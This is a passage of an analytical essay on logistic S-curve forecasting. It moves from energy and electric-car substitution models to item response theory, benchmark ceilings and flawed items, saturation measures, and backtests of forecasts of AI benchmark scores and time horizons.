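### Did known ceilings do better?

Market shares should be the most favourable case for a sigmoid, since they cannot exceed 100%. In 1971, Fisher and Pry modelled the market share of a new product replacing an old one as a logistic curve with L = 1. In this model, the logit of the share rises in a straight line, and the forecaster has to estimate only the growth rate k and the midpoint t0.

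The Fisher-Pry model assumes that the new product eventually takes the whole market. According to Modis, Fisher and Pry themselves warned that a substitution may stop early because some segments of the market are "locked". Market share by definition still could not exceed 100%, but the actual ceiling would be lower, and the forecaster would have to estimate it.

Cesare Marchetti used a similar model from 1977 to forecast the world's energy mix. He plotted the shares of wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power on a logit scale, where each share rises in a straight line, peaks, and then falls in a straight line as newer sources displace it. The lines fit more than a century of data well, and he extended them far into the future.

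The shares of coal and gas had begun to deviate from the model's lines by the mid-1960s, before Marchetti published. Supporters of the model expected the deviations to disappear, but they grew. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis still used the model unchanged in 2002, although the shares had been fairly flat since the mid-1980s and fuels had largely stopped replacing one another. Modis, who is sympathetic to Marchetti's work, concludes that the model is "unquestionably no longer valid". Only oil's share roughly followed the forecast, and it too has since deviated.

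Modis tried to repair the model by grouping the energy sources differently. Three years later he updated the results in Modis (2024), *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*. The two sets of forecasts for 2050 are far apart:

| Share of world energy in 2050 | Data to 2018 | Data to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 56% | 30% |
| Renewables other than hydropower | 5.4% | 28% |

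BP, which supplied the data, had restated its figures between the two forecasts, and this accounts for much of the change in renewables. Their share starts at about 1% in the first forecast and 7% in the second, and grows by a factor of four or five in both. The change for coal and oil is harder to explain this way. Their combined share starts at 63% in one forecast and 57% in the other, but falls about four times as fast on the logit scale in the second. Knowing that shares must add up to 100% did not make the slope easier to estimate.

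The same two papers forecast total world energy use with an estimated ceiling, and that forecast shifted as well. The first paper put the curve's midpoint in 1997, give or take three years at 90% confidence, and the second put it in 2005. With three more years of data, the estimated share of the curve already complete also fell from 70% to 62%.

In *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars*, Jung, Schröder and Timme (2023) fitted three models to the number of battery-electric cars between 2011 and 2022: an exponential, a logistic curve, and the Bass model, a sigmoid that separates buyers who act independently from those who imitate others. In the logistic and Bass models, they set the ceiling at the total number of passenger cars, which they assumed would stay constant. They then calculated when half of all cars would be electric.

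| Region | Exponential | Logistic | Bass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Europe | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
| United States | 2028 | 2029 | 2033 |
| World | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |

The exponential and logistic dates are only a year apart because the logistic model needs just one more doubling to bring the electric share to one half. In the exponential model, the share itself doubles about every 15 months. In the logistic model, the odds (the electric share divided by the remaining share) double at about the same pace. The share and the odds are nearly equal when the share is small, but the odds have to reach 1 for the share to reach one half. Jung and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that their dates depend little on the choice of model.

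But all three models leave out how long cars last. At its midpoint, a logistic curve rises by k/4 of its ceiling per year. With the fitted European growth rate of 0.51, electric cars would have to replace about 13% of the fleet each year around 2031. If cars last 15 years on average, electric cars can replace only about 7% of the fleet in a normal year, even if every new car is electric. The forecast would then require people to scrap working cars early or the fleet to turn over unusually fast. Even if the ceiling is right, the forecast date could be several years too early.

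These regional dates are all still ahead, so it is too early to judge the forecasts. A useful comparison will be possible in 2030. For that year, the International Energy Agency's scenarios projected that battery-electric cars would make up 15% of the world's fleet, while the Bass model, the slowest of the three, projected 31%.

In the historical cases, knowing the ceiling helped less than the mathematics would suggest. A fixed limit rules out impossible forecasts, but it would not have ruled out any of Marchetti's. He was wrong about whether the substitutions would continue. Although Hubbert's ceiling was only an expert guess, he did better for several decades because the date he was forecasting depended only weakly on it. But Pearl and Reed and the COVID-19 forecasters estimated ceilings that were too low, and the quantities grew past them. Modis's ceiling for shale oil may also prove too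 low.

### A less selective sample

These examples don't show how often S-curve forecasts fail. People remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or that were right for a long time before failing, and critics of sigmoids collect the failures. Forecasts that were roughly correct and unremarkable are missing from the list.

The review by Tsai and colleagues comes closer to a fair sample. They searched systematically for studies that extrapolated technological trends and included only those that tested their forecasts on data not used for fitting. Of the 327 papers they read in full, 25 met this and their other criteria.

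At least five of the 25 studies compared an S-curve with a different kind of model, and the S-curve did worse each time. A grey model beat the Gompertz and Bass curves for the efficiency of organic light-emitting diodes. A standard time-series model, which extrapolates from recent values and changes, beat the Bass model for patents on coherent light generators. In two studies, on concrete skyscrapers and on passenger aircraft, the model that did best described how a technology and its components affect each other's progress. The broadest of the five covered 25 technologies in six markets, from car batteries to computer memory, and a "step and wait" model did best when the last five years of data were held out.

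These results are weaker evidence against the logistic curve than they seem. Moore's law, an exponential, also did worse than the winning model in three of the five studies, so the results don't show that forecasters should assume unlimited growth. The researchers had designed some of the winning models themselves, and people may not publish a comparison in which their new model loses to an old one. In another study, of long-range airliners, the logistic curve and linear regression both gave useful forecasts of when new aircraft models would enter service.

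Tsai and colleagues also left studies of adoption out of their review, because they were interested in technical performance. Adoption is where forecasters most often know the ceiling in advance, so even this better sample can't show how much knowing the ceiling improves forecasts.

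## Why test scores follow an S-curve, and where their ceiling lies

Marchetti knew that market shares could not exceed 100%, but he had no reliable theory of how quickly one fuel would replace another. Test scores are a better case for a sigmoid. They also have a maximum, and a theory of measurement explains why they rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as test-takers improve.

### Item response theory

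In item response theory, the probability of solving an item is the logistic function σ(β(η − α)), where η is latent ability, α is the item's difficulty, and β, the item's discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, β equals 1 for every item. Success then depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, as *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) points out. The odds of success are exp(η − α), so each extra unit of ability, called a logit, multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

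If model A is one logit more able than model B, A's odds of success are 2.7 times B's on every item, easy or hard. Analysts can therefore compare models that took different tests, if enough models and items overlap.

Researchers had applied the theory to AI by the time of *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018). It is now common in AI evaluation, but *Position* (2025) warns that leaving it implicit can lead people to confuse ability with accuracy. Accuracy counts every item equally, but *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a correct answer to a hard item affects an ability estimate differently from a correct answer to an easy one.

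Ability has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every η and α leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every β. *BRIDGE* (2026) addresses this by tying the difficulty scale to how long people take on the tasks. The choice of a logistic curve also determines which gains in score count as equal gains in ability, so "steady growth in ability" means growth that is steady on the model's scale.

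### From steady ability to an S-shaped score

Suppose ability starts at η0 and rises by g per year. Substituting η0 + gt for η gives

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−βg(t − t0))), with t0 = (α − η0)/g

This is a logistic curve in calendar time. Its ceiling is 1, its growth rate k is βg, and its midpoint is the date when ability equals difficulty.

For example, if a test's items all have the same difficulty, with β = 1, a model whose ability is two logits below that difficulty scores 12%. If ability then rises by one logit a year, the next five yearly models score 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The yearly gains are 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points, although ability rises by the same amount each year. The gains shrink because the later models have few failures left to eliminate.

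The damping in this curve comes entirely from the test, but scores would also flatten if ability stopped growing, so the flattening alone doesn't show whether ability has slowed. To find out, an analyst can give the models a harder test or take the logits of the scores. In the example, the logits are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which form a straight line. If ability had slowed, the line would bend.

Logits get less reliable as scores approach 100%. On a test with 500 items, the standard error from sampling is about 0.09 logits at a score of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%. A year's progress in the example would be obvious near 50% but hard to measure at 99%.

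### Tests with easy and hard items

Real tests mix items of different difficulty, so the total score is an average of many logistic curves with different midpoints. That average usually isn't a logistic curve. The table shows scores on three tests for models that gain one logit a year. In the first test, all items are equally hard. In the second, difficulty is spread evenly over ten logits. In the third, half the items are four logits easier than average and half are four logits harder.

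| Year | Equal difficulty | Even spread | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% | 25% |
| 4 | 12% | 30% | 44% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 88% | 70% | 56% |
| 10 | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 97% | 94% |

The even spread stretches the S and makes its middle almost straight, at just under 10 points a year. A logistic curve fitted to the level and slope at the midpoint would predict 88% five years later, but the actual score would be 93%. Taking the logit of the total score doesn't fix this, because a steady gain in ability of one logit a year appears as 0.40 logits a year just after the midpoint and 0.83 five years later, so ability seems to accelerate.

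The two clusters are more likely to mislead a forecaster. Up to year 6 the scores look like a finished S-curve with a ceiling of 50%, because the models have solved the easy items and have barely started on the hard ones. The scores then rise again as the models begin to solve the hard items. Someone who estimated the ceiling from the scores up to year 6 would probably accept 50%, while a forecaster who knew that the items were sound would reject it.

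In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the logistic equation to whole benchmarks instead of single items, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, and the slope reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. They assumed that scores rise roughly linearly with capability unless a test is far too easy or far too hard, and chose the sigmoid as a simple approximation. The fit was fairly good, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Estimated capability at the frontier also rose roughly linearly over time, although the fit used no dates. This supports the worked example's assumption that ability rises steadily, at least for the period studied. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same method.

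A single ability number misses some specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one. They also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them. A forecaster may therefore know the ceiling of a new test but not when scores will start to climb.

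Items also differ in discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer, and found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within each. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. A logistic curve is therefore a useful approximation of the total score, but how good it is depends on the mix of items.

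### Floors, and ceilings below 100%

So far, scores have run from 0% to 100%. Guessing raises the floor of a multiple-choice test, while wrong answer keys and faulty tests can lower the ceiling, because a model that solves such an item correctly gets no credit for it. With a floor of c and a ceiling of L, the equation becomes

p = c + (L − c)·σ(β(η − α))

and rearranging it gives

ln((p − c)/(L − p)) = β(η − α)

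The ordinary logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the special case where c = 0 and L = 1.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used item ceilings to look for wrong answer keys. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. For each item they fitted, they compared a curve with a ceiling of 1 to one with a ceiling of 0. If the zero ceiling fits better, stronger models are less likely to choose the official answer, which suggests that it is wrong.

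This comparison flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. About 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Land and Bikel checked their results mainly against labels from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, so the accuracy figures partly measure agreement among AI systems. They also inspected flagged items by hand and found errors that benchmark builders had copied from older benchmarks.

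The ceiling of the whole test is roughly the average of the item ceilings. If a tenth of the items have wrong keys and the rest are sound, the best achievable score is about 90%. But unsolved items aren't necessarily faulty. Land and Bikel note that a low fitted ceiling can also mean that an item is too hard for every model tested so far.

On the eight safety benchmarks, adding parameters for guesses and for slips by capable models rarely improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. This may not hold for multiple-choice tests, where a model can pick the right answer by chance.

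A test might also have a ceiling below 100% even if it contains no mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. The share is 1 for arithmetic and lower for creative writing, because readers disagree about what is good. Extra context can raise the ceiling somewhat, but it can't remove differences in taste. This is a plausible reason to expect lower ceilings on ambiguous tasks, but it doesn't give forecasters a value of L, because the definition uses units of information and test scores are usually percentages.

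### Two audits of the ceiling

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

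OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. The remaining seven had other problems.

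If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks, the ceiling would be about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning showed that it had information about a required parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. If the 31 solved tasks are among the 82, the ceiling for a model with this information is at least 90%. The ceiling therefore depends on a model's training data, and scores can rise past 84% without any improvement in programming skill.

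FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had a larger share of errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 338 problems, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch had corrected errors in 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this figure refers to the whole benchmark. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems.

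Earlier, Epoch AI had reviewed a random subsample a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. A forecaster relying on that estimate would have put the ceiling near 95%. In May 2026, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. If a third of the problems had unreachable answers, the ceiling of the old version was about 67%, and a score of 50% was three-quarters of what was achievable. The 42% figure doesn't imply a ceiling of 58%, because some of the errors may have left a problem answerable.

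Correcting a benchmark also moves its ceiling. A series that combines scores from the old and new versions of FrontierMath mixes two curves, and the jump between them could look like sudden progress.

### The cost of a wrong ceiling

Suppose the true ceiling is 90% and ability rises by one logit a year, starting at the midpoint. The yearly scores are then 45%, 66%, 79% and 86%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% and takes ordinary logits will calculate yearly gains of 0.85, 0.69 and 0.45 instead of 1.00. This apparent sharp slowdown comes entirely from assuming the wrong ceiling.

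Assuming a ceiling that is too low has the opposite effect. If the true ceiling is 100% and the assumed one is 90%, the first two yearly gains after the midpoint appear as 1.24 and 2.36. In the third year the score passes the assumed ceiling, and the calculation fails. Ignoring a floor distorts the early part of the curve. If the floor is 25% and the analyst ignores it but makes no other errors, the yearly gains starting three years before the midpoint appear as 0.25, 0.47 and 0.70, which looks like acceleration.

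On SWE-bench Verified, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 100%, about 0.58 if it is 90%, and about 1.15 if it is 84%. The estimated gain therefore more than triples between the highest and lowest of these ceilings, and the correct ceiling depends on how many of the flawed tasks were passable. Even if we knew the ceiling, we would not know how much of the gain was skill, since some of it may have come from exposure to the tasks in training.

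The correction is simple when good estimates of the floor and ceiling exist. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied it to WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code. The paper rescaled each accuracy p to (p − c)/(L − c), using the floors (c) and ceilings (L) supplied with the benchmark, and set negative results to zero before fitting the item response model.

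### When a benchmark stops separating models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnant, because better models may still get measurably different scores on it.

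To measure saturation, they take the best score s1, the fifth-best score s5 and the standard error SE of the difference between them. They then calculate

R = (s1 − s5)/SE and S = exp(−R²)

The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the measurement error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the top five were 11.4 points apart, and S was 0.22. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

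The index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster. It uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so a high value isn't evidence that a ceiling exists. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues attribute to stagnation. A forecaster who set L at 79% would repeat the mistake from the two-cluster example.

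The count of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate standard error. They treat a test with n items as if it had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. MATH-500 therefore counts as having about 22 items. With all 500, its index would be about 0.14, in their "low" category, although the gap between first and fifth place would still be within the usual 95% margin of error. In their sensitivity check, using the full number of items kept the ranking of benchmarks similar, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

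Of the features tested as predictors of saturation, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent when all the features were considered together. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though age alone did not have a statistically significant effect. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. This is partly automatic, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the saturation index for the same gap in scores.

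Several common safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more resistant to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, perhaps because experts include harder items, which leave more room below the ceiling.

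## Backtests of S-curve forecasts of benchmark scores

Item response theory explains why a score follows an S-curve when ability rises steadily, but a forecaster still has to estimate how fast ability will rise. A backtest checks such estimates by fitting a method only to earlier data and scoring its forecasts against later data. Researchers who backtest benchmark forecasts usually fix the ceiling in advance, so the errors are mostly in how fast and when scores rise.

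### From compute to scores

Early sigmoid forecasts of benchmark scores did not use dates. They used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, describe the approach. The logit of the score is a straight line in the logarithm of compute C:

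ln(p/(1 − p)) = a·log C + b

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted S-curves to the benchmark scores of models from several developers. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), he could predict the overall score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks.

Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues measured ability more directly, from the scores of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to condense these correlated scores into a few weighted averages, or components. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. They then fitted a sigmoid to predict scores on other tasks from the first three components.

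To test the method, they fitted it to 47 models that had used at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On several tasks where performance had seemed to jump unpredictably, these predictions were much more accurate than predictions from compute. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, and that September the curves also predicted the scores of 20 newer models well.

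These are strong tests of predicting scores from ability, but they don't forecast dates. Someone must run a new model on several benchmarks before predicting its score on another. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), five known scores predicted the others to within 4.83 points for 27 newly released models, and ten known scores reduced the error to 2.57. A forecaster looking a year ahead has no scores from the future model and must predict its ability as well.

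### One step or two

Pimpale and colleagues ran the most relevant backtest. They compared six methods using 38 models and six benchmarks, which cover instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning.

Their one-step method fits a logistic curve directly to the input x, which is either the release date or the logarithm of compute:

y = σ(ax + b)

It uses only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) has beaten.

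The two-step method first fits a straight line to the ability z of the frontier models, then a sigmoid from ability to score, using all the models:

z = cx + d
y = σ(ez + f)

For z, they tried the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

Substituting the line into the sigmoid gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is a logistic curve in x with growth rate ec. Both methods therefore extrapolate the same kind of curve to the same ceiling. The two-step method can do better because it estimates the second step from every model instead of only the few at the frontier.

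For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

| Ability measure | From compute | From release date |
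|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

For forecasts that started from the date, the extra step cut the typical error from 12.5 points to about 8. Going through Elo made forecasts from compute much worse. A likely reason is that Elo also depends on how developers refine a model after its main training. For example, Gemma-2-27B had a higher Elo than Llama-3-70B despite using about a third of the training compute.

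In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted sigmoids to the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They then checked whether 98% of the models released in the next few months also scored below the curve. On four of six benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising. A fixed curve in compute misses that progress, some of which is captured by release date.

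Pimpale and colleagues also found that the ability of frontier models rose almost linearly with date, with an R² above 0.91. Part of this rise is automatic, since a model joins the frontier only if no earlier model beats it. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a much weaker relationship in its own set of models, where a logistic curve in release date explained about half the variation in the main ability factor. The date probably predicts the best model's ability well but any particular model's poorly.

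### What the errors leave open

All six methods end with a sigmoid, so the comparison can't show whether a sigmoid forecasts better than a straight line. The scores also barely reached the part of the curve where the ceiling matters. On four of the six benchmarks, the best model in the data scored 56% or less.

An error of 8 points is less impressive on benchmarks where scores hardly changed. On the science benchmark GPQA, every model scored between 23% and 38%, so a constant forecast of 30% would never have missed by more than 8 points. The fitted curves also don't account for the 25% score expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test windows lasted only two months and that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

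Zhang and colleagues compared different shapes. Their sigmoid missed the 98% target by 2.2 points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. The simpler sigmoid was therefore no less accurate than the flexible curve, but they tested it only within the range of compute they had already observed.

Fixing the ceiling in advance avoids estimating one that is impossibly high. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted logistic curves, Gompertz curves and straight lines to the record scores on five benchmarks, with seven to ten points each. The best-fitting curve for HumanEval, a programming test, had a ceiling of 104%. A straight line fitted best on two mathematics benchmarks, but it will also eventually pass 100%.

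Krakauer's other two ceilings, 94% for the knowledge test MMLU and 92% for a hard subset of GPQA, are at least possible. They could reflect faulty questions or the tendency of fitted sigmoids to flatten too early. On MMLU, the Akaike criterion favoured the logistic curve over the line by only 1.1 points, too little to establish that the score was levelling off.

### Choosing the ceilings for three harder tests

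After the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks that test models as agents, which use tools over many steps. Two of these are SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, which has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Both scores are the fraction of tasks solved, so the researchers set the ceiling at 1.

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems and no natural maximum score. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a human expert's solution. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67, the average of the benchmark authors' estimates of the best achievable result on each task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* averages a different list of task maxima and gets 1.82. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gives about 2.0.

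The disagreement over the ceiling matters less while scores are low. Claude 3 Sonnet, with an Elo of 1201, scored 0.15 on RE-Bench, and a later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an Elo of 1284, scored 0.51. A logistic curve through these two points gives 1.10 after another gain of 83 Elo points if the ceiling is 1.67, and 1.17 if it is 2.0. An error in the assumed speed of progress could easily change the forecast by more.

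### The forecasts for January 2026

All three forecasts predicted Elo from release date, then score from Elo. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. Their low-elicitation set-up gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their low-elicitation set-up and 62% with the best public one.

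The table compares their forecasts with the closest matching results from models released by the end of 2025. The last column converts the error into time, using the rate of progress the forecasts imply.

| Benchmark and set-up | Forecast | Reached | Forecast curve was |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 77% | about 12 months too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, best public | 87% | 81% | about 3 months too fast |
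| Cybench, best public | 66% | 82% | about 6 months too slow |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | up to 17 months too slow |

For example, the simple-set-up forecast for SWE-bench Verified rises from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028, or about one logit a year. Models actually reached 77%, which is one logit above 54%, so the forecast was about a year behind. Measuring the error in time is useful because almost any forecast looks accurate when scores are near a ceiling. If a score gains 1.7 logits a year, a six-month error amounts to 20 points at the midpoint but less than 2 points at 97%.

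The 77% comes from a leaderboard that, according to SWE-bench, runs every model in a minimal command-line environment with no special tools. This set-up is about as simple as the one in the forecast, though not identical to it. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on this leaderboard and Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.8%. *AI in 2025* gives 74% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which is still 20 points above the forecast.

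The other results come from Epoch AI. For Cybench, 82% is the best reported score, so it should be compared with the high-elicitation forecast of 66%. There was also a low-elicitation forecast of 55%, but no reported score is a good match for it. *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% on a subset of 35 tasks. Its score on the full 40 would be between 78% and 90%, so the 66% forecast was too low even if the model would have failed all five missing tasks.

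The RE-Bench result is the least certain. Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model's improvement over earlier Gemini models was especially large on two of the tasks. If the model had scored zero on the two missing tasks, its average would be 0.81, still above the forecast of 0.73. The forecast would then have been about three months too slow instead of 17.

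In three of the four comparisons, progress was faster than forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through more pre-training, just as developers were starting to train models to reason at length before answering. No result exceeded the assumed ceiling, so the errors came from the speed of progress and from differences in set-up.

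### Later milestones

The forecasts for reaching 90% had similarly mixed results. With high elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues expected SWE-bench Verified scores to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. This forecast was close. *SWE-bench Verified*, from There's AI For That, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% on 16 April 2026, and Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview, which was not yet generally available, at 93.9% that month. Both sites are aggregators, so the exact date is uncertain.

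The forecast for the simple set-up was 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a similarly minimal agent on 1 September 2026, at least 16 months earlier than forecast. The two forecasts had scores with the simple and elaborate set-ups staying far apart for years, but newer models seem to need much less help from an elaborate set-up. The 97% score also means faulty tests limited scores less than OpenAI's audit suggested, at least for models that may have seen some of the tasks in training.

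The high-elicitation forecast was that Cybench scores would reach 90% in December 2026, with an interval starting in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 100% on Anthropic's subset of 35 tasks. Even if it had failed all five omitted tasks, its full score would have been 87.5%, so it was at or near the milestone ten months early. The forecast for matching the human expert on RE-Bench was also December 2026, but its interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be very useful for planning.

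People forecast about as well without a formal model. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI reports that their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. The first two forecasts were close to the high-elicitation curves, and the third was much closer to the result than the curve was.

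Some respondents expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because it was on the steep part of its S-curve. This was the wrong basis for the forecast, because the shape of an S-curve doesn't determine how fast scores rise. Going from 71.7%, the best score when the survey closed, to 88% required a gain of 1.06 logits, but models gained only 0.51. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar overestimate in the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

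### Forecasting from the first few scores

A sigmoid faces its hardest test on a new benchmark, where scores have only just begun to rise. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* compares four models on it: 5% for one released in June 2025, 14% for one in September, 18% for one in October and 31% for one in November. These selected models don't include every record score, but they are enough for a simple backtest. The next table shows the results of fitting a one-step logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to the logits of these scores.

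| Scores used | Forecast for 50% | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | April 2026 | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| First three | March 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
| All four | February 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |

The best score is now 95%, reached no later than early October 2026. The forecast from the first two scores was at least three months too late, which is still good for a curve based on 5% and 14%. Each extra score made the forecast date earlier because the logits were rising faster over time.

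In this case, the forecast was useful because the ceiling was known. It could not have been estimated from the four scores, because their percentage growth was speeding up and the best-fitting logistic curve therefore has an infinite ceiling, which makes it an exponential. Fitted to the logarithms of the scores, that exponential predicts impossible scores, passing 100% in March 2026 and 200% about two months later.

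A forecast that includes a ceiling can still be badly wrong about when a score will be reached, as FrontierMath shows. The best score was 2% in late 2024, until OpenAI reported about 24% for o3 within a month of the benchmark's release. If the two scores are a month apart, a logistic curve through them reaches 90% about five weeks after the o3 result. At the end of 2025, the best score was 40.7%. Between the o3 result and then, the logit of the best score rose about 40 times more slowly than during that first month. Using Epoch AI's own measurement of o3, 18.7%, delays the forecast date by only a week or two.

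The problem was treating one jump as a trend. Survey respondents made a similar but smaller mistake. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast for FrontierMath was around 30% too low before OpenAI announced o3 and around 10% too high afterwards.

Early scores on a small benchmark are also very noisy in logits. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, for example, originally had 50 problems. Solving two problems instead of one raises the logit by 0.71, while solving 26 instead of 25 raises it by only 0.08.

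Suppose the best model solves two of the 50 problems and a model released six months later solves five. A logistic curve through these scores with a ceiling of 100% reaches 90% about 27 months after the second model's release. If the second model had solved four problems, the curve would take 38 months to reach 90%, and if it had solved six, 21 months. With the same ceiling, a difference of one problem moves the forecast date by six to eleven months.

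## Rival curves fitted to AI time horizons

Forecasters can fix the ceiling of a benchmark score in advance, but anyone who fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizon has to estimate the ceiling from the data. The choice of curve largely determines the forecast. From much the same measurements, analysts have projected either a plateau at a few hours or a rise to 125-year tasks by about 2030.

### METR's straight line

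Kwa and colleagues fitted the line

ln h = a + bt

where h is a model's 50% time horizon and t is its release date. The doubling time, (ln 2)/b, came out at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Extended forward, the line reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

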